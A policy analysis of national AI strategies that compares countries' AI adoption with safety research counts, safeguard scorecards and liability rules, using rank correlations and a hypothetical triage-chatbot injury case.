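# AI deployment, safety research and liability rules in national AI strategies

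## What national AI strategies promote and how they assign responsibility

A national AI strategy sets out a government's goals for artificial intelligence and how it plans to achieve them. Governments use these strategies mainly to promote AI by funding research, training workers, and helping businesses and public offices adopt the technology. Most also say that AI should be ethical. Making it safe takes other instruments, such as research into how AI systems fail and laws on who pays when they hurt someone. A government can do a lot to promote AI and little to make it safe. It is an open question whether the countries that lead in AI tend to fall behind on safety research and liability law, partly because "lead" and "fall behind" can each mean several things.

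*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counts a document as a national AI strategy if it deals strictly with AI and covers a whole country. This excludes general digital strategies with a chapter on AI, and plans for one ministry or one industry. It includes documents that governments call action plans or policy frameworks. Most observers regard Canada's 2017 strategy as the first, and China and Finland followed the same year. The number of countries with a strategy rose from 68 at the end of 2022 to 95 at the end of 2025, when another 30 governments were drafting theirs.

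Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a government can use a strategy to allocate money without giving an affected person any enforceable right. A statute can create a duty, though legislators may leave its working details to later rules. Voluntary guidance can describe good practice more precisely than a statute and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. On the paper's five-point scale for legal force alone, the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5, while Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which is detailed but voluntary, would get a 2. A strategy that doesn't mention compensation is weak evidence about a country's law, because the rules on injury are usually in civil codes and court decisions much older than AI.

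### What governments put in their strategies

Faveri and Bhasin read 74 strategies, noted recurring themes, and then reread every document to mark each theme as present or absent. They counted both versions when a country had updated its strategy, so the 74 documents come from fewer than 74 countries.

| Theme | Strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
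| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | fewer than 35 each |
| Legislative and regulatory efforts | fewer than 30 |
| Public consultation | fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Support for safety is harder to count because Faveri and Bhasin give no totals in their text for the several themes that touch on it, such as "safe and responsible AI" and "addresses safety and ethical risks". The closest measure is the gap between two rows of the table. Nearly every government endorses ethical AI, but well under half describe legislation as a way to achieve it. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", meaning ethical language without commitment.

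No theme covers liability or compensation. Faveri and Bhasin drew their themes from the documents, so this suggests that governments rarely treat compensation as a separate subject in a strategy. The evidence is weak, because a passage about compensation could fall under the broader theme "develop legislation or regulation". The sample is also old, since 51 of the 74 documents date from 2022 or earlier and ChatGPT was only released to the public in November 2022. Faveri and Bhasin say that newer plans give more weight to safety frameworks, so the totals probably understate how much governments now write about safety. They also excluded 11 strategies that were not in English.

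A smaller study, *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), rated how strongly the strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union emphasise development and safety. Emphasis on development was high in all 14. Emphasis on safety was high in Nigeria and Morocco, low in six countries (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia), and in between in the others. Even where safety was prominent, governments mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and said little about the dangers of much more capable systems. The ratings are Iluobe and Selvan's own judgements, and they depend on which documents are read. For example, Ethiopia's strategy rated medium-high on safety, while its leaders' speeches rated low. Iluobe and Selvan also think the institutions behind these strategies probably can't carry out everything the strategies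 say about safety.

Canada's latest strategy, "AI for All", promotes both AI adoption and safety. When he launched it on 4 June 2026, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) set a target of raising AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. The full text, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* from ISED (the federal ministry for innovation and industry), has six pillars, the first of which is protection. Under it, the government promises C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a certification scheme for trustworthy products, work on watermarks that identify AI-generated content, and new privacy and online safety laws. The strategy's reasoning is that safety measures support adoption because people won't use AI they don't trust.

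The key actions under the protection pillar include no rule on who compensates an injured person. The government does promise to hold those responsible for online harms accountable, but that is a narrower commitment. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the ministry's summary of its public consultation, lists "strong security frameworks and liability laws" among the main themes from more than 11,300 respondents. The strategy may omit a compensation rule partly because Canada's constitution leaves civil injury law largely to the provinces.

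The United States government aims for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", according to the White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) treats the plan as part of a wider change of tone. In 2023 the G7 governments drew up a code of conduct for AI developers that was largely about risk, but their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". Also in 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability, and the British government kept postponing its AI bill. Kraus, writing in August 2025, notes that the trend was not uniform, since American states were still passing AI laws. Canada hosted the summit that issued the prosperity statement, but a year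 later its government put protection first in its own strategy.

### Who builds, who deploys and who answers

Deployment means putting AI systems to use in a country's economy, public services and daily life. The systems are often built in another country. A developer is a company or group that trains a model or builds an AI system, and a deployer is an organisation that puts the system to use, for itself or for its customers. The United States and China are home to the developers of the strongest frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore stand out for the share of their people who use AI. The usual measure is the AI user share, Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period.

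AI deployment can differ between individuals and businesses in the same country. According to its own strategy, Canada ranks 15th in the world for use by individuals, at 37 percent, but only 12 percent of its businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Canada also has a long record in AI research and its own frontier developer.

If a country's hospitals and banks rent foreign models, its government has little direct say over how developers train and test those models, but it keeps full authority over what the hospitals and banks do with them.

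Safety research is work on finding, measuring and preventing harmful behaviour or misuse of AI systems. Governments fund some of it through AI safety institutes, which are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. Their official names vary. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Safety research can show what a system might do, but it does not by itself oblige companies to act on the findings, nor does it compensate people who are harmed.

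Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Under negligence, also called fault liability, the duty arises only if the defendant took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it arises whether or not the defendant was careless. Much depends on which side bears the burden of proof, meaning that it must prove a disputed fact and loses if it can't.

An accountability duty is something a company must do by law whether or not anyone sues, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents or submitting to an audit. Prabhakar and colleagues likewise ask for separate evidence on who bears responsibility, who supervises independently, and what redress an injured person has. A country can have a well-staffed regulator but no workable route to compensation, or the reverse.

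Some of these rules apply before harm occurs and others after. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) treats assessments and licences as conditions that a high-risk system must meet before deployment, and recommends liability insurance and compensation funds for harm that still occurs. Incident reporting fits both groups because it follows one accident and may prevent another. Rules that apply before harm can protect people who would never sue, but the regulator has to know what to look for. Compensation rules don't require that foresight, but they depend on an injured person realising that an AI system was involved, proving the claim, and finding a defendant with money.

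### A patient sent home

Suppose a software firm builds a triage chatbot, which asks about symptoms and advises how soon to see a doctor. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model rented from a larger AI company. A clinic buys the chatbot for its front desk. A man with diabetes comes in feeling sick and short of breath. The receptionist types in the symptoms he describes, and the chatbot advises him to rest and book an appointment later in the week. He has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and two days later he is in intensive care.

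Here, the AI company is the developer of the model, and the software firm is the developer of the chatbot. The clinic is the deployer, and the receptionist is the user. The injured person is the patient, who never used the system and may not know it exists.

The mistake is realistic. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of true emergencies, and ketoacidosis was one of the conditions it missed. Because the test used an early-2026 product, it does not show how often a current one would fail.

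A licensing rule for medical software might have caught the error in advance by making the software firm test its chatbot on emergencies. A safety institute might also have tested whether the underlying model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, without checking its answers about diabetes. A duty to report the error would come too late for this patient, but the report could warn other clinics that use the same product.

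The injured patient needs someone to sue, but each possible defendant can blame another. The clinic bought a product that its maker described as fit for triage. The software firm can blame the model, whose inner workings it can't inspect. The AI company may have forbidden medical use in its terms of service. The receptionist followed the clinic's instructions. Under negligence, the patient would have to show which of them was careless and that the carelessness caused his injury, but the companies hold most of the records. Under strict liability, he wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but he would still have to show that the advice caused the harm. If he has the burden of proof and can't meet it, he bears the loss.

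Many health systems already use AI without liability standards written for it. *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025), from the World Health Organization's European office, reports the answers of 50 governments. AI-assisted diagnosis was in use in 64 percent of the countries and patient chatbots in half, but only 8 percent had liability standards for AI in health. In the other countries, a patient can usually still bring an ordinary malpractice or product claim, but neither the patient nor the clinic can know in advance how a court will divide the blame. This uncertainty seems to hold back deployment too. Legal uncertainty was the most common barrier to adoption, reported by 86 percent of the governments, and nearly all of them thought clear liability rules would help AI spread (UN News, 2025).

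### Three meanings of "falling behind"

In the plainest sense, a country falls behind when it lacks safeguards such as a body that tests models, a duty to report incidents, and clear rules on who is responsible when AI harms a patient. This holds even if hardly anyone there uses AI. The evidence comes from comparing the country's laws and budgets with those of other countries, and the 8 percent figure from WHO/Europe is an example. *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, an article from the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), describes a WHO/Europe report recommending that governments judge progress by their readiness to govern AI rather than by speed of deployment.

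A country can also have weak safeguards relative to how much it uses AI. Suppose two countries have the same laws and equally few inspectors, but one in ten clinics uses triage chatbots in the first and nine in ten do in the second. Far more patients in the second country depend on the same limited protection. Identifying such a gap requires measuring both use and safeguards and judging how much protection a given amount of use requires, for which there is no agreed standard. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* reports that 74 percent of EU countries use AI diagnostics and 63 percent use chatbots, above the figures for the wider European region. So an EU country might well have stricter law than a neighbour outside the Union and still have more patients exposed to an uncovered risk. These figures are rough, and they count countries rather than patients, so a pilot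 project at one hospital can count as much as a national service.

Safeguards may also be adequate but arrive after the technology is already in wide use. Showing this requires dates. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its bans on certain practices applied only from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. In 2026, as Prabhakar and colleagues record, the EU revised the timetable for several duties on high-risk systems. New liability rules usually don't cover earlier injuries, so they may not help a patient hurt in the interval. UNRIC's *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* argues that harm to people grows the longer governance lags behind deployment, and reports that fewer than half of countries have checked whether their existing law fits. A single survey can't show whether the remaining governments are slow or don't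 intend to act. That would require asking the same questions again some years later and comparing the answers with a record of when their clinics began using the tools.

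## Whether countries that use AI most have weaker safeguards

Existing figures allow a rough test of the simplest way a country can fall behind, which is to lack safeguards. Microsoft estimates how many people use AI in each country, and other groups count safety papers or score governments on their rules. Among the rich countries where AI use is most common, those with more users score slightly worse on safeguards, but the difference could be due to chance and almost disappears when the United Arab Emirates is excluded. Across rich and middle-income countries together, those with more users tend to score better. Neither result shows causation, and every measure leaves out something important.

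### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 70.1 percent, followed by Singapore at 63.4 percent and Norway at 48.6 percent. The United States ranked 21st at 31.3 percent.

These are estimates built up from a sample, and the steps matter for how far to trust them. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

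AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The share of Microsoft users who use AI comes from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft if their owners allow it. The researchers keep only people who were active for at least 90 minutes in a month and count how many visited one of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek.

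In some countries, particularly in Europe, most people refuse to share this data. Where the rate of sharing is below the world average, the researchers combine the country's own figure with the global one, giving the global figure more weight the fewer people share. For example, if a country shares data at half the average rate, 40 percent of its observed users use AI, and the global figure is 20 percent, the two figures get equal weight and the estimate is 30 percent. This makes the estimates more stable where data is scarce, but it moves them closer to the global figure. Some European countries may have more AI users than the table shows, and a gap of one or two points between two of them means little.

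The other two terms extend the estimate from Windows desktop users to everyone else. The researchers divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share, compare the result with the working-age population, and rescale it so that no country gets less than 0.1. They then use each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic to estimate how many people use AI on their phones. Because many people use AI on both, the researchers subtract the overlap. If 30 percent use AI on a computer and 40 percent on a phone, they take the overlap to be 30 percent of 40 percent, or 12 percent, for a total of 58 percent. This calculation assumes that the two habits are unrelated, but people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone too, so Misra and colleagues expect the final figure to be slightly too high.

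China is the hardest case to judge because Microsoft has limited telemetry there, as it does in Russia and Iran. The paper's main table puts China's share at 15.4 percent, based on pooled data going back to late 2024. Over that time, its share, measured over rolling three-month periods, rose from 8 to 20 percent after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a popular model in January 2025. The paper's list of services includes DeepSeek and the chatbots of Baidu and Alibaba, but not Doubao, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. China is absent from Microsoft's 25 leading economies for early 2026, but its true position is hard to know from such limited data.

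The measure also covers only one part of deployment. It counts people who open a well-known AI service, however rarely, and excludes AI inside other products. The triage chatbot in the earlier example isn't one of the 19 services, so neither the receptionist nor the patient would count as an AI user. A country could run much of its health service on AI and still have a low user share.

### Counting safety papers

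The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts research papers on AI safety by country. Between 2019 and 2024, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 of them and authors at Chinese organisations to 6,772. Germany, Britain and India followed with 2,300 to 2,600 each. Among highly cited papers, the United States and China still lead, with 1,643 and 916, but Singapore is seventh with 165, ahead of India and Italy with 100 each.

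The countries that build the strongest models therefore produce the most safety research, which is partly a matter of size. Dividing the counts by population gives a different picture:

| Country | AI user share, early 2026 | Population in 2024 (millions, rounded) | Safety papers per million people | Highly cited safety papers per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 63.4% | 6.0 | total not published | 27.5 |
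| Britain | 42.2% | 69 | 36 | 4.5 |
| Australia | 39.5% | 27 | 44 | 8.5 |
| Canada | 37.3% | 41 | 36 | 5.1 |
| United States | 31.3% | 340 | 35 | 4.8 |
| China | 15.4% (to mid-2025) | 1,410 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

Singapore has the second-highest user share in the world and more than five times as many highly cited safety papers per person as the United States. That counts against the idea that heavy users leave safety research to others. The evidence on the United Arab Emirates is much weaker. It isn't among the ten countries with the most highly cited safety papers, so it has at most 99, the total for South Korea in tenth place. With about 11 million people, its rate could be between zero and nine per million, and the top of that range is well above the American rate.

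The per-person figures favor small countries. ETO credits a paper to every country where at least one author works, and researchers in small countries often write with colleagues abroad. A paper by one person in Singapore and five in California counts as one paper for Singapore and one for the United States. A single university can also account for much of a small country's total. Nanyang Technological University contributed to 75 of Singapore's 165 highly cited papers.

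The count also depends on what qualifies as a safety paper. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which summarises an earlier release of the data, describes a deliberately broad definition covering safety, security and related concerns. A paper on making image recognition more reliable could count the same as one on whether a frontier model would deceive its operators. A machine learning model selects the papers and sometimes includes wrong ones. The count excludes papers published only in Chinese. It also excludes unpublished research, which could matter a lot for companies that test their own models. China's true total is therefore certainly higher than the 6,772 counted, and America's is probably higher than its count too.

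The estimates also change between releases. In the earlier summary, American authors contributed to 30 percent of safety papers from 2018 to 2023, but in the current table the figure is 21 percent for 2019 to 2024. Moving the period by one year could hardly cause such a drop, so some of it probably comes from changes in the data or in how ETO calculates the shares. Small differences between countries are therefore unreliable. The difference between Singapore and the United States is large enough to remain even if the estimates are well off. So is the difference between the United States and China, unless several times more work is published only in Chinese than in English.

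Papers are a measure of research activity rather than of protection, and a government can read the findings of researchers in California for free.

### Two scorecards for safeguards

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest measure of safeguards. Researchers in 135 countries gathered public evidence of what each government did about AI between November 2023 and September 2025. The index gives equal weight to five dimensions: inclusion, ethics, labour, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within each dimension, AI policies make up 60 percent of the score, the work of civil society groups 10 percent, and general conditions such as the rule of law 30 percent. Binding law scores higher than voluntary guidance. The average country scored about 35 out of 100.

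The Trust and Safety dimension is the closest to this subject. Its policy part covers safety and security, access to redress, impact assessments, and AI-assisted misinformation and violence. Its general conditions include cybersecurity, data protection, consumer protection and how peaceful the country is. These conditions may well affect how safe people are from AI, but a country can improve them without doing anything about AI.

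The index's treatment of European Union members strongly affects the ranking. Adams and colleagues credit each member with EU law on ten topics, including all four policy topics under Trust and Safety. This is fair in the sense that EU regulations bind companies in every member state, but it gives a member government a good score for a law it didn't have to write itself. The government also gets the credit early, because the evidence stops in September 2025, when many of the AI Act's duties did not yet apply.

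The index also penalises governments that use AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass biometric surveillance. The penalty takes 4 to 10 percent off a country's overall score but doesn't change its scores on individual dimensions. The Trust and Safety scores therefore don't reflect the penalties given to the United Arab Emirates, Israel, France and the United States.

A newer assessment, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), covers fewer countries in more detail. It looks at how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual meeting in Wuzhen, China. The leaders of its AI safety programme include Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Chinese institutions wrote the report,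 with contributions from Chinese AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, as well as the British Standards Institution and the safety group SaferAI. Some companies subject to the rules therefore helped describe them, but the report sets out its criteria in full, which makes its judgements easier to check.

The assessors answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public evidence up to the end of August 2026. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers for each of 22 topics, and they describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". Nearly half of the 24 countries reached those tiers for safety research. This requires a national safety research body or programme, at least one national report on AI safety or risk since 2024, and either dedicated funding of any amount or an official framework for assessing risk.

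Only about a quarter of the countries reached the same level for what the World Internet Conference calls the boundaries of responsibility. To reach it, a country's law must set out duties for at least four of five groups (developers, providers, deployers, end users and regulators), and its authorities must have enforced those duties or issued formal guidance since 2024. This test is harder to meet than the one for research, which requires a research institute and a report, though governments may also find it easier to fund research than to decide who is responsible.

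More importantly, none of the questions behind the responsibility tier is about whether an injured person can get compensation. The assessors count only rules that specifically address AI, so a country whose ordinary courts would compensate the diabetic patient could still be placed in the bottom tier.

### Matching use with safeguards

The World Internet Conference gives no overall scores, so the index is the better source for comparing countries one by one. The index covers 22 of Microsoft's 25 leading economies, all except Sweden, Denmark and Taiwan.

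A rank correlation is a simple way to compare the two lists. It ignores the size of the gaps between countries and looks only at their order. This suits the index, where nobody can say what a gap of ten points means in terms of people protected. Spearman's rank correlation, usually written ρ (rho), is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of countries, d is the difference between a country's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If countries that use AI more have weaker safeguards, ρ should be clearly negative.

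| Country | AI user share (%) | Rank by use | Trust and Safety score | Rank by score | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1 | 1 | 42.82 | 21 | −20 | 400 |
| Singapore | 63.4 | 2 | 55.18 | 17 | −15 | 225 |
| Norway | 48.6 | 3 | 75.75 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Ireland | 48.4 | 4 | 76.60 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 47.8 | 5 | 74.55 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Spain | 44.2 | 6 | 73.80 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
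| New Zealand | 43.0 | 7 | 38.82 | 22 | −15 | 225 |
| Britain | 42.2 | 8 | 66.01 | 14 | −6 | 36 |
| Netherlands | 42.1 | 9 | 83.67 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Qatar | 41.8 | 10 | 50.63 | 19 | −9 | 81 |
| Australia | 39.5 | 11 | 66.56 | 13 | −2 | 4 |
| Belgium | 39.0 | 12 | 73.74 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Israel | 38.1 | 13 | 44.07 | 20 | −7 | 49 |
| Switzerland | 37.8 | 14 | 71.48 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Canada | 37.3 | 15 | 53.10 | 18 | −3 | 9 |
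| South Korea | 37.1 | 16 | 63.52 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Austria | 34.1 | 17 | 70.08 | 11 | 6 | 36 |
| Hungary | 32.2 | 18 | 69.10 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| United States | 31.3 | 19 | 59.21 | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Germany | 31.1 | 20 | 76.86 | 3 | 17 | 289 |
| Poland | 31.0 | 21 | 73.50 | 9 | 12 | 144 |
| Italy | 30.2 | 22 | 79.49 | 2 | 20 | 400 |

The squared differences add up to 2,046, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2,046) / (22 × (22² − 1)) = 1 − 12,276/10,626 = −0.16.

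The rank correlation (ρ = −0.16) is in the direction expected if countries that use AI most had weaker safeguards, but it is small and could easily arise by chance. With 22 countries, two unrelated rankings would give a ρ above 0.43 or below −0.43 about one time in twenty.

The special treatment of EU members might distort the result. They take eight of the top nine places for Trust and Safety and five of the bottom six for use. If EU law explains their high scores, the result may partly reflect lower AI use among Germans, Poles and Italians than among Emiratis.

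Leaving out the ten EU members and reranking the other 12 countries removes that problem. The order by score is then Norway, Switzerland, Australia, Britain, South Korea, the United States, Singapore, Canada, Qatar, Israel, the Emirates and New Zealand. The squared differences add up to 348, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 348)/(12 × 143) = 1 − 2,088/1,716 = −0.22. This is slightly more negative than the result for all 22 countries, so EU law doesn't explain why the correlation is negative. But with only 12 countries, chance alone would often produce a correlation this large. It would produce one stronger than about 0.59, in either direction, only one time in twenty.

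### How much the choice of countries matters

The sample is so small that one country, the United Arab Emirates, accounts for almost all of the negative relationship. It ranks first for use and second from last for safeguards. Without it, ρ is −0.04 for the remaining 21 countries and −0.01 for the remaining 11 outside the EU.

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest candidate in the table for a country with weak safeguards relative to its AI use. Seven in ten working-age people there use AI, and only New Zealand has a lower safeguards score. But the Emirates' result can't support a general rule that countries with high AI use have weaker safeguards, because Ireland and Norway rank in the top five for both use and safeguards.

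A second problem with the sample is that all 22 countries are fairly rich, which can hide a relationship that exists in the world as a whole. The G20 has a wider range of incomes, and the index covers 17 of its 19 member countries, all except Russia and Türkiye. Microsoft's list for early 2026 includes only 25 economies, so the G20 calculation uses older user shares from Misra and colleagues, which run to mid-2025.

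| Countries compared | Number | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI users | 22 | −0.16 |
| Leading AI users, without EU members | 12 | −0.22 |
| Leading AI users, without the Emirates | 21 | −0.04 |
| Leading AI users, without EU members or the Emirates | 11 | −0.01 |
| G20 countries | 17 | +0.52 |
| G20 countries, without EU members | 14 | +0.37 |
| G20 countries plus the Emirates and Singapore | 19 | +0.26 |

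In the G20, countries where more people use AI tend to have better Trust and Safety scores. Excluding France, Germany and Italy weakens the relationship, and adding the United Arab Emirates and Singapore weakens it further, but it stays positive. AI use and overall index scores are also both higher in the Global North than in the Global South. Microsoft reports a user share of 27.5 percent in the North and 15.4 percent in the South, and the average overall index scores are 55 and 27, respectively.

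Income is a more likely explanation for much of the pattern than AI use leading governments to protect people from it. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 worldwide between the share of people using AI and income per person. Richer people can afford computers and internet connections, and richer governments can afford regulators, lawyers and testing institutes. The World Internet Conference also found that high-income countries were better prepared overall. If income raises both use and safeguards, the two will rise together even if neither affects the other. Income could even hide a harmful effect of heavy use, if wealth strengthened safeguards more than use weakened them.

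One way to address this is to compare countries with similar incomes. Norway, Singapore and Qatar all have an income per person of roughly $80,000 to $88,000 in the paper's table. Singapore has the most AI users of the three, followed by Norway and then Qatar. Norway has by far the highest Trust and Safety score, followed by Singapore and then Qatar. This comparison shows no obvious trade-off between AI use and safeguards, but three countries are far too few to rule one out.

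Among the countries that build frontier models, the United States ranks near the bottom of the 22 for use and 16th for safeguards. China scores 64.16 for Trust and Safety, slightly above the United States and well above Singapore. These two countries have by far the most safety papers but middling scores for safeguards, so strong research doesn't seem to guarantee strong rules.

### Rules on paper and rules in practice

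All these calculations rely on the index scores, which reflect what governments have written down more reliably than what they have done. Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were acting on their frameworks in only 55 percent of cases. Even that figure is generous, because it counts training courses and workshops as implementation. These were the most common kind, found in 70 countries, while only 28 countries had set up an independent oversight body. For access to redress, 43 percent of countries had some kind of framework, but only 24 percent had any government activity.

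The index counts documents and doesn't measure whether companies follow them. Accounting for compliance could change the order of the 22 countries, though it's hard to say in which direction. The index gives more credit for binding law, so it tends to rank countries that rely on guidance lower. In the Middle East, voluntary frameworks cover 46 percent of the index's policy topics and binding ones only 3 percent. Singapore also relies heavily on voluntary guidance. If companies in these countries follow the guidance closely to stay on good terms with the government, the index understates how well people are protected, but if they ignore it, the low scores are deserved.

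Another limit is that neither scorecard gives much weight to public compensation for injuries. New Zealand has the lowest Trust and Safety score of the 22 countries. Across the whole index it scores 84 for general conditions and only 30 for AI policy, so its problem is mainly a lack of rules about AI. But since 1974 it has had a public scheme that compensates people for accidental injuries regardless of fault. Someone hurt by a medical error there may find it easier to get help than in a country with a detailed AI law, whether or not software was involved.

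For these reasons, the scores are better evidence of how much attention a country gives AI than of how safe its people are from it. A low score suggests that a government has written few rules for AI, but none of the four sources measures whether people there suffer more harm.

### One date

Even with perfect scores, comparing countries at a single date couldn't show whether weak safeguards led to heavy AI use or resulted from it. If the Emirates really does have weak safeguards, several explanations would fit its row in the table equally well. Light rules may have helped AI to spread, or AI may have spread too fast for lawmakers to keep up. A government eager for growth might also have pushed AI use hard and put off regulation, in which case neither caused the other.

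Comparing countries at a single point in time also can't show whether safeguards came late. The user shares are from early 2026, but the evidence on safeguards ends in September 2025, so the comparison misses any rules that governments adopted after that in response to the latest growth in AI use.

Following countries over time would help, but the records are still short. Microsoft's figures go back only to the first half of 2025, though they already show large changes, such as South Korea's rise from 25.9 to 37.1 percent by early 2026. The index has appeared twice, but Adams and colleagues rebuilt its scoring between editions, so a change in a country's score may reflect the new method. Their third edition will cover the two years to September 2027. If the scoring stays the same, researchers should be able to check whether the countries where AI use grew fastest added fewer safeguards than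 the rest.

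## Why fast deployment might displace safety work or support it

The figures do not establish cause, so much of the argument is about how deployment might affect safety work. Some people expect deployment to displace safety work because the two compete for investors, officials and political attention. Others expect it to help because many faults appear only in use, and a country with many users has more to lose from an accident. The displacement argument is fairly strong for countries that build frontier models, but weaker for countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which mostly use models built elsewhere.

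### How deployment could displace safety work

Governments compete for AI investment, and companies can often choose where to put their offices and data centres. If strict rules raise companies' costs, each government has a reason to offer lighter rules than its neighbours, even if all would prefer strict rules everywhere. India's technology ministry, for example, told companies to get approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after the industry objected. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) gives this example but argues that good regulation attracts investors because they want predictable law. It cites studies showing that countries with stronger contract enforcement get more foreign investment. Those studies are weak evidence about AI rules, because contract enforcement protects investors while safety testing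 mostly costs them money.

Companies can also use their revenue and connections to resist regulation. Kraus writes that France first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then about 18 months later, in late 2023, joined Germany and Italy in asking for voluntary self-regulation instead. In the meantime, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, had warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Mistral was new and had much less money than its American rivals, so this looks more like a government protecting a national champion than a company using large sales revenue to gain influence. The attempt at least partly failed, since the final Act does regulate general-purpose models.

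A country without its own AI developers may still face pressure from the country that supplies its models. Kraus notes that in February 2025 President Trump ordered plans for tariffs and other measures in response to foreign rules that harm or discriminate against American technology companies.

Staff shortages might matter more in poorer countries. The few officials who understand AI may have to write both the adoption plan and the safety rules, and a minister can more easily show the public a new digital service than a prevented accident. The Tony Blair Institute reports that regulators in the Global South often lack experts and lose trained people to jobs abroad. By March 2024, only seven African countries had drafted AI strategies, and none had comprehensive AI regulation. However, most of these countries have relatively few AI users, which suggests that a lack of staff can keep rules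 weak whether or not a government promotes AI.

Finally, some of the harm falls on people abroad. A country that builds a frontier model keeps much of the profit, but if criminals use the model for cyberattacks, many of the victims will live elsewhere. Its government therefore has less reason to insist on safety than a world government would. This argument hardly applies to a clinic's triage chatbot, because any patients it misleads are local and can complain to their own government.

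### The race to build first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to show how competition can push developers into taking risks. It works as follows:

1. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
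3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore always cost speed.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, because winning only pays if the AI works. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives:

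s = µ/(en)

This holds when µ is less than en. Otherwise, every team chooses complete safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity lowers these risks to zero and 60 percent. Information also matters. If the two teams with full enmity learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent.

The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and the first team to finish takes everything. A hospital in Singapore isn't racing to build the first powerful AI, so the model gives no reason to expect weak safeguards there. The model is more relevant to American and Chinese developers, if being first is worth that much to them.

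Some experimental evidence suggests that rivals affect safety choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could develop AI safely or unsafely. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game have much less at stake than companies, so the size of the effect may be different for companies.

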